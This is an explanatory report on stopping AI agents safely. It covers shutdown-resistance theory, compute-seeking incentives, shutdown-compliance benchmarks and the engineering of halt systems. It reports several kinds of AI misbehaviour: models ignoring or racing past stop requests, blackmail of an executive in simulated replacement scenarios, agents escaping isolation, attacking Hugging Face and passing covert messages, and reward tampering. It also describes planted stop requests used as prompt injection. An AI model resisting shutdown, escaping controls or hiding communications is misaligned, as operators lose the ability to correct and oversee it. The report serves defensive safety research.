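Suppose the reward is 1, the discount γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10 and standing still is worth 2. Q-learning's target is 10 whether or not an operator makes the agent stand still. Sarsa's target falls from 10 to 2.8 when the operator steps in, so the agent learns to avoid situations where that happens. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa's update use an action a′ chosen by the agent's ordinary policy, even when an interruption made the agent do something else. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*,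 summarises the approach roughly as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

Q-learning loses this protection if the software records a budget cut-off as the end of the run. The target is then only the reward, without the value of a next state, so Q-learning also arrives at 3.57 in the earlier example. A learner that does not learn to avoid an operator's stops can therefore still learn to avoid running out of budget.

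The theorems also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration gradually fades. To keep exploring, the agent must sometimes ignore an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that two schedules for θ work, where n counts visits to a state and c is a constant of at most 1:

θ = 1 − c/√n, or θ = 1 − c/log t

With c equal to 1, the agent ignores 10% of interruptions on its 100th visit to a state under the first schedule, and 7% after a million steps under the second. A smaller constant lowers these rates but slows exploration. A hard limit can't let the agent ignore any interruptions. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a permanent shutdown.

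Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense if it explores slightly more than its original design specifies. It is uncomputable, so nobody could build it, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off.

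These results are hard to apply to language models. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. The GRPO training method is one of these. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the theory's states exclude the agent and its shutdown signals, though a capable agent may know about both. A deployed model with fixed weights also doesn't learn from each cut-off, so for most current agents what matters is what they learned during training.

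### Several agents

A group of agents can be unsafe to interrupt even if each agent learns safely on its own. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when the rear car is close. So the rear car learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops interrupting even though his own car still obeys him completely.

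Their definition requires that interruptions don't prevent agents from exploring every action, and that the likelihood of interruptions doesn't affect how an agent updates its values after a given state and action. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet both conditions using Q-learning, but agents that see only their own actions can't.

The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1, explores at random 20% of the time, and always plays 1 when interrupted. Without interruptions, it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. If operators interrupt it half the time, it plays 0 in only 5% of rounds. This halves the first agent's average reward for playing 0, though that agent can't observe the interruptions.

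El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted and excluding those steps from learning. This works because, in their model, whether an interruption occurs doesn't depend on the outcome of the step. But budget cut-offs fall mainly on long attempts. If a method succeeds in 40% of runs and hits the cap in the other 60%, discarding the capped runs would make it look successful every time.

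### Corrigibility and compute

Safe interruptibility is part of corrigibility, a broader property that Nate Soares and colleagues named in 2015 to describe agents that accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates their criteria. The agent should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not cause its own shutdown, create only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its goal normally.

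Running out of budget doesn't clearly count as shutdown under these criteria, because nobody has asked the agent to stop. An agent could meet all five criteria and still buy more compute. The last criterion even gives it a reason to, if compute helps with the task. The requirement about successors covers child agents that ignore a request to stop, but not child agents created to get around a spending limit.

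Nayebi proves that no single reward can guarantee all five criteria in every environment with three features: shutting down earns nothing from then on, some disasters earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. For example, if the normal maximum is 1 per step, tampering yields 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, then tampering is worth at least 27, honest work at most 10 and shutdown 0. The result depends on the agent being able to tamper, and outside enforcement is meant to prevent that.

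Nayebi's alternative scores the agent on five separate measures: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. If the agent learns the measures imperfectly, the probability of failure stays below a bound proportional to the errors. An owner would still have to add the budget to the conditions the agent must preserve, for example as "the spending limit still works", because otherwise extra compute can raise the task score without affecting the off switch.

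A budget can make an agent's corrigibility easier to check. Nayebi shows that no method can always tell whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, for the same reason that no method can always tell whether a program will halt. But an auditor can certify in a practical amount of time that the agent is safe over a limited number of steps.

### Agents that don't compare runs of different lengths

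In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect how likely its shutdown button is to be pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that it cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without it, and try to cause the press if it prefers what would happen after it. The same reasoning applies to a token counter, since an agent that expects to achieve more with extra tokens has a reason to keep the counter from running out.

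Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It may prefer a good 50-step run to a bad one, but has no preference between a 50-step run and a 100-step run, so it has no reason to pay for more steps. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way on small grids, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the run. One score, neutrality, is highest when the agent is equally likely to produce each available length. The other is:

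usefulness = sum over lengths l of Pr(l) × (coins collected in length l / most coins possible in length l)

The agents came close to the highest possible score on both measures. Thorstad objects that the usefulness measure doesn't capture a loss of performance. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten, an agent that always lengthens the run collects ten, while a neutral agent, which chooses each length half the time, averages 5.5, yet both score 1 for usefulness. Hudson adds that neutral agents treat even a tiny chance of continuing past a shutdown command as if it were certain, so they don't reliably accept shutdown.

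Thorstad's objection is weaker for budgets, because the owner has already decided how long the run should be. An agent that does its best within that length, without trying to change it, is almost what the owner wants. But a neutral agent can still exceed its budget, because it lengthens the run half the time when doing so has no downside for it. The owner must therefore still control who can lengthen the run.

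### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method lets the agent refuse a stop without penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid the stop in other ways that carry a penalty. The method rewards each action according to the value that action would have if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting the stop. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it doesn't plan to protect future rewards.

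In the earlier cut-off example, accepting this stop and refusing all later ones is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 under the original goal.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and refuse the stop | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the cut-off and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the cut-off and accept | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Continue and accept the stop | 8.2 | 10 + δ |

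The best choice is now to continue working and accept the stop if it comes. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the method keeps the original goal's choice of actions, apart from accepting stops. The same comparison between 10 and 9 made disabling unattractive when the learner looked past the cut-off. It depends on disabling losing some value, since a way of preventing stops without any loss would also be worth 10 + δ.

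Because the method leaves the agent's original choice of actions unchanged, it also leaves in place any incentive to seek compute. If a faster machine helps the agent earn more per step, the agent will still seek one. If running out of budget counts as an interruption, the agent will accept it but act beforehand as if it won't happen, so it may run out before writing its results.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes Vincent Conitzer's idea of an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent can't achieve this goal and does useful work instead, while one capable of escaping its controls shuts itself down. But if running out of budget counts as being switched off, even the weak agent could achieve its goal by wasting tokens.

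Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that expects good rewards from familiar behaviour and treats large losses as possible from anything new. When its prospects look poor, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that the agent won't cause any simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor does. So it probably wouldn't raise its own spending limit before a mentor did, but a mentor who raised it once would set a precedent. The proofs assume that the interaction never ends, so they don't cover an agent with a fixed budget.

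### Whether the danger is overstated

Thorstad argues that none of the usual arguments shows that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threaten a catastrophe. Staying on may help an agent with one goal, but it can have many others, including respecting what people want. A request to stop also suggests that continuing would do harm, so an agent that would otherwise keep working may prefer to stop.

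This second reply is much weaker when applied to budgets. Reaching a token limit means the allowance is gone, which is no sign that the work is harmful. An agent that cares about its owner could reasonably think the owner would want it to finish a job that is nearly done. An agent could also overspend without the indifference to human life that Thorstad finds implausible.

It remains unclear how training carries over to new situations. An agent can't learn by trial and error to raise a cap that was fixed throughout training, but after deployment it might have a payment tool or permission to start other agents. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that every reward function consistent with good behaviour in training is equally likely, and conclude that avoiding shutdown can be very likely in new settings. Thorstad replies that models generalise from related cases, and that a model that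 has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. If Thorstad is right, training agents to respect many kinds of limit should help with unfamiliar ones.

### What current models do

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would stop when asked to at various points in recorded work sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

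Without the signature check, the way a request was worded made a large difference:

| Reason given for stopping | Non-compliance, software repairs | Non-compliance, command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the token budget used | 20.6% | 31.1% |
| A human overseer ordered an emergency halt | 0.9% | 3.1% |

Of the six messages tested, models complied least with the budget warning and most with the overseer's order. The warning told the model to stop at once but also implied that 5% of the tokens remained. One model, Kimi K3, responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". It treated the instruction to stop as a deadline, which would be a sensible response to an ordinary budget warning. The non-compliance may therefore reflect the mixed message more than any desire for compute.

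Models didn't always comply after confirming the operator's identity. In the developer sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Biyani and colleagues note that these stated reasons don't establish the real cause.

Obeying every stop request is also a failure if attackers can send them. When Biyani and colleagues planted stop requests in files and query results, with no signature check in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. Gemini had been among the more compliant models when the requests were genuine, and Qwen had been the least compliant on command-line tasks.

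Older experiments with deliberately extreme scenarios found much higher rates of misbehaviour. In an Anthropic study cited by Perez, leading 2025 models facing replacement in a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of misbehaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16%, compared with 26% for minimising effort. An agent that does too little may therefore be the more common problem for someone setting budgets.

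Agents have also bypassed restrictions outside such scenarios. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found ways around their isolation, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the program scoring them. The incident shows that agents can get past technical restrictions, but not that they were seeking compute or avoiding shutdown. None of these studies measured how often models try to obtain more compute, so the theoretical incentive can't be compared with an observed rate.

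### One signal or two

A designer can train an agent to treat the end of its budget and an operator's stop as the same event, or keep them separate. The table shows the incentives when extra budget buys only more steps and avoiding a stop costs something:

| How training counts them | Plans for the end of the budget | Gains by extending the budget | Gains by avoiding an operator's stop |
|---|---|---|---|
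| Both as endings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both as truncations | No | No | No |
| Budget as an ending, stop as a truncation | Yes | Yes | No |

Separate signals let the agent plan for the limit it can see without learning to avoid the operator, but they don't remove its incentive to seek a larger budget. In the earlier example, five steps with no risk of an early cut-off are worth 4.1, while giving up 1 for an unlimited budget would be worth 9.

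The owner could give each extra step a penalty equal to its reward, so that the agent gains nothing by extending the run. This relies on the agent valuing its work correctly, but a decoy can make worthless work look valuable. If the agent may ask for more budget, it also gains by exaggerating its progress, so the decision to grant more should depend on an outside check of that progress.

Separating budget messages from stop orders makes the agent's task harder, because it has to tell them apart. An operator who stops an agent by cutting its remaining budget to zero uses the same signal the agent has learned to plan around. An attacker could send a false budget warning to make the agent rush. A budget message should therefore report only how much is left, while a stop order should come through its own verified channel and not give the budget as the reason. In Biyani and colleagues' tests,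 adding the signature check and its instructions cut non-compliance with the budget warning on software repairs from 20.6% to 1.5%. Models still disobeyed that warning more often than any other message on those tasks.

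## Building a stop that works when resources run out

Even an agent that accepts every stop order can fail to stop safely, because stopping takes resources too. Someone has to notice the problem and decide what to do, the order has to reach the right software, and half-finished work may need cleanup. These steps are often needed just when the budget is gone or the service is overloaded.

### How exhaustion defeats a stop

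An agent may run out of tokens before it reaches a safe state. For example, if an agent changing a customer's flight cancels the old booking first and then exhausts its budget, the customer is left without a seat even though the limit worked as intended.

A stop order can also get stuck in a queue. Suppose a service handles five requests a second and an attack increases the load to six. The queue grows by one request a second, so after an hour it holds 3,600. If the service treats a stop order like any other request, an order sent at that point waits 12 minutes while the agents keep running. An order sent after two hours would wait 24 minutes.

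Child processes may outlive their parent, like the background processes in *Agents of Chaos*. If the only list of them was in the parent's context, ending the parent makes them harder to find.

The people who review alerts can be overwhelmed as well. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each alert can clear 30 an hour. If an attacker sets off 300 an hour, the backlog after the first hour is 270 alerts, and the next one waits nine hours.

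### When the attacker wants the stop

An attacker can also drain the budget to force a stop halfway through an irreversible action. In the flight example, the attacker could pad the reply to the cancellation so heavily that the agent has no tokens left to book the new seat.

The simplest protection is to reorder the steps. If the agent books the new seat before cancelling the old one, a stop between the two steps leaves the customer with two seats instead of none, and someone can cancel one later.

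The gateway can also set aside enough tokens for the whole sequence before the agent begins. If changing the flight takes up to four calls and each reserves 12,000 tokens, the gateway must set aside 48,000, and an agent with 40,000 left shouldn't start. Even then, a booking tool that keeps failing can use up all 48,000, so the order of the steps still matters.

### A stop that needs no model call

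If a stop is sent as a message to the agent, the model needs budget to process it, and the agent may misinterpret or ignore it. It is safer to revoke the agent's access to its model and tools through a separate channel that doesn't share a queue with ordinary requests.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of this kind that OpenAI uses in its research to track jobs using its models, including agents in training and evaluation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitor sends Control Room the job's identity. When the job next requests model output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program didn't include a way to stop it.

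OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, puts the longest delay between a halt order and the end of model output at 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The halt system, Control Room, covers all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Services for customers have separate arrangements. Control Room stops model output, so it wouldn't by itself end a script that an agent had already started.

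A lot can happen in 35 seconds:

1,000 agents × 100 tokens a second × 35 seconds = 3.5 million tokens

That costs only $77 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. But if each agent makes a tool call every 500 tokens, the group makes 7,000 calls, and any of them could delete a file or send a payment.

Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer than carrying out a stop order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a case from September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another 2.5 hours. In that time, 1,000 agents at the same rate as before would produce 900 million tokens, about 257 times as many as in 35 seconds.

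A deadline for deciding can shorten this delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before that case, says the company expected staff to pause a job if they couldn't rule out a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If the September alert had that priority, the stop came two hours late.

Control Room is also designed to fail closed, so if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs can't get any model output until it works again. An outage therefore can't disable the stop, but an attacker who crashed Control Room could halt all the research that depends on it. A crash could also leave an agent between two steps, with no model available to help it clean up.

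### A reserve for winding down

An owner can hold back part of the budget for reaching a safe state:

budget for work = total budget − wind-down reserve

The right reserve depends on how much work a stop would leave unfinished. Suppose an agent has 200,000 tokens and is moving customer records to a new database. Each record takes 300 tokens to move and 200 to move back. If a stop means undoing everything, the agent has to allow 500 tokens per record and can move only 400 records. If it completes each batch of 100 before starting the next, it never has to undo more than one batch, so it can reserve 20,000 tokens and move 600 records.

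Saving tokens may not be enough, because the agent can't use them if it has reached its provider's usage limit or the service is overloaded. The owner therefore also needs to reserve time, money and access to the service, preferably through an account that ordinary work can't use.

A program written in advance can undo unfinished work without a model call, which avoids most of these problems. Many databases already work this way. They can group changes into a transaction and undo the whole group if it doesn't finish. But such a program can only undo steps its designer anticipated, and it can't reverse some actions, such as sending an email.

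The case for a wind-down reserve rests mainly on this reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested a recovery pool, but it was used for further attempts at the task, not for leaving unfinished work in a safe state.

### Checkpoints before irreversible actions

A checkpoint is a planned pause at which software saves the agent's state and checks whether the agent may continue. Before an irreversible action, the software should confirm that the remaining budget covers both the action and the wind-down. It should also record an identifier for the action, so that someone can find out after a stop whether the action happened.

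Checkpoints that require human approval are already common. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. Their report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Under another principle, human oversight, they describe products from OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain that pause an agent before consequential actions. The agent resumes only after a person makes an explicit decision, which the system records.

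The more approval requests people get, the less attention they pay to each. Bengio and colleagues cite warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity about "approval fatigue", in which users approve actions without examining them, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it deliberately. If an agent takes 200 actions and only five are irreversible, its owner will probably decide more carefully if asked only about those five.

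If nobody answers, the agent should stay paused. At a well-placed checkpoint, this usually only delays the work, because the irreversible action hasn't started. An attacker could still block work by triggering many requests, so the owner should also limit how many each sender can trigger.

### Keeping track of child processes

A register of child processes should list each process, its parent, its budget and how to end it. The harness has to keep this list outside the agent and refuse to start any process that isn't on it.

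When a stop order arrives, the harness should first block new processes, then withdraw access to models and tools, and then end every process on the list. If it began by ending processes, one of them could start another after the harness had read the list.

Short-lived permissions help if the register fails. If each child's permission expires after 60 seconds unless the register renews it, an abandoned child loses access within a minute. With 1,000 children, the register must make about 17 renewals a second. Ten-second permissions would stop abandoned children sooner but require 100 renewals a second. An overloaded register might miss some of these and stop healthy work.

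A register can't show links that agents create themselves. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a service for distributing software packages. According to 日本時事新聞, the service became unstable and went down on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. An unexplained failure in a shared service may be an early sign that agents are doing something their owner doesn't know about.

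Tracking is harder when agents delegate work to other companies' agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that it can be hard to tell who is accountable in a large network, and that central oversight may be impossible. The paper proposes keeping agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, where they reach outside data only through approved gateways. An owner can't end a process on another company's computers, but a gateway can cut off that process's access and payments.

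The proposal is a framework for future networks of agents and does not test such a gateway. Bengio and colleagues recommend that whoever coordinates a group of agents should oversee the whole chain of delegation. They leave for future work the question of how to end sub-agents and background tasks when an agent is retired.

### Responses short of termination

An owner doesn't have to choose only between letting an agent run and ending it:

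| Response | What can continue | When it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | All work, at a lower rate | Usage is unusual but the cause is unclear | One harmful action can still get through |
| Block new child processes and irreversible actions | Reading and drafting | The agent may be looping or following a decoy | It can still waste tokens |
| Pause | Nothing, but the state is saved | A person needs to investigate | The task may miss a deadline |
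| Wind down | A short list of clean-up actions | The budget is nearly gone | The agent may misuse the allowance |
| Terminate | Nothing | The agent seems compromised or a pause has failed | Work may be left half-finished |

Slowing the agents limits waste while people investigate. During a 30-minute review, 1,000 agents would produce 180 million tokens at 100 tokens a second each, but only 18 million at ten tokens a second. Each response also needs a deadline, after which the software moves to a stronger response. Otherwise, a backlog of alerts could leave a looping agent running at the slower rate for hours.

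凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring already raises an alert or pauses a job directly, depending on the risk. The full sequence in the table is a recommendation, and finding its best thresholds would require testing.

### Stopping at once or winding down

Whether to let an agent wind down depends on how likely it is to be compromised. Suppose an immediate stop leaves a mess that costs $200 to repair, and a compromised agent could do $10,000 of damage while winding down. If q is the probability that the agent is compromised, and winding down otherwise avoids the repair, the expected costs are:

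stop at once: $200

wind down: q × $10,200

The second formula includes the repair because a compromised agent may not clean up. Winding down is the better choice when q is below about 2%. q may be that low for an honest agent that has reached its budget, but an agent that has just tried to bypass its isolation should lose access immediately.

An attacker can try to influence this choice by hiding signs of an attack to gain time, or by triggering a false alarm to force a damaging stop. A clean-up program prepared in advance makes the choice less important, because the owner can stop the model at once and still clean up.

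If only the agent can do the clean-up, its wind-down allowance needs strict limits. Some models rushed to finish when warned that their budget was nearly gone, and an agent could spend the allowance trying to do the same. The gateway should grant the allowance only once per task, permit only actions such as saving work and releasing locked files, refuse new child processes and set a fixed deadline. The total across agents also matters. If 1,000 agents each get 10,000 tokens, they can use 10 million, almost three times what they would produce in the 35-second delay.

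### Resuming safely

After an agent exhausts its budget, it should stay stopped, even once the budget refills, until someone other than the agent has found the cause, checked which actions went through and removed any material an attacker planted. If the agent instead restarts automatically each midnight, a loop that uses up a daily cap of $150 costs $4,500 over 30 days.

Restarting every agent at once can cause another overload. If 1,000 agents each re-read 100,000 tokens of context, the service receives 100 million tokens of input at once. If the cached copies have expired, this input costs $440 at the uncached price for Opus 5.5. Starting with ten agents would reduce the initial load to 1 million tokens and limit the damage if the original fault remained.

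OpenAI has used staged restarts for its own research. After the July incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It first restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a similar process for a model that worked on long tasks. After unexpected failures, the company paused staff access, used the failures to design new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

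These examples illustrate the practice but don't show how much difference the stages made. The new controls didn't prevent another breach in September, after the July restart had begun, although monitors caught it quickly. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

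### Who has the authority to stop an agent

A working stop is useless if nobody with access to it has the authority or the will to use it. Perez recounts a fatal accident near Boston in 2026, when a man became trapped in an escalator and people passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic or informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact proportions.

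Existing rules provide little help. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance documents in Perez's survey contain binding requirements to be able to stop an AI system. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when work may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a way to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but rarely gives enough detail to determine what that state is.

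Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, and emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level. The argument for stops at outside layers is that several companies may control parts of the same system, stopping one part may leave others running, and a capable agent may get around a stop. Hugging Face, for instance, stopped the July intrusion with its own defences before it knew where the attack came from.

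A stop at an outer layer can also affect many people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An agent relying on either model could have lost it mid-task, and a wind-down that needed the same model would have failed too.
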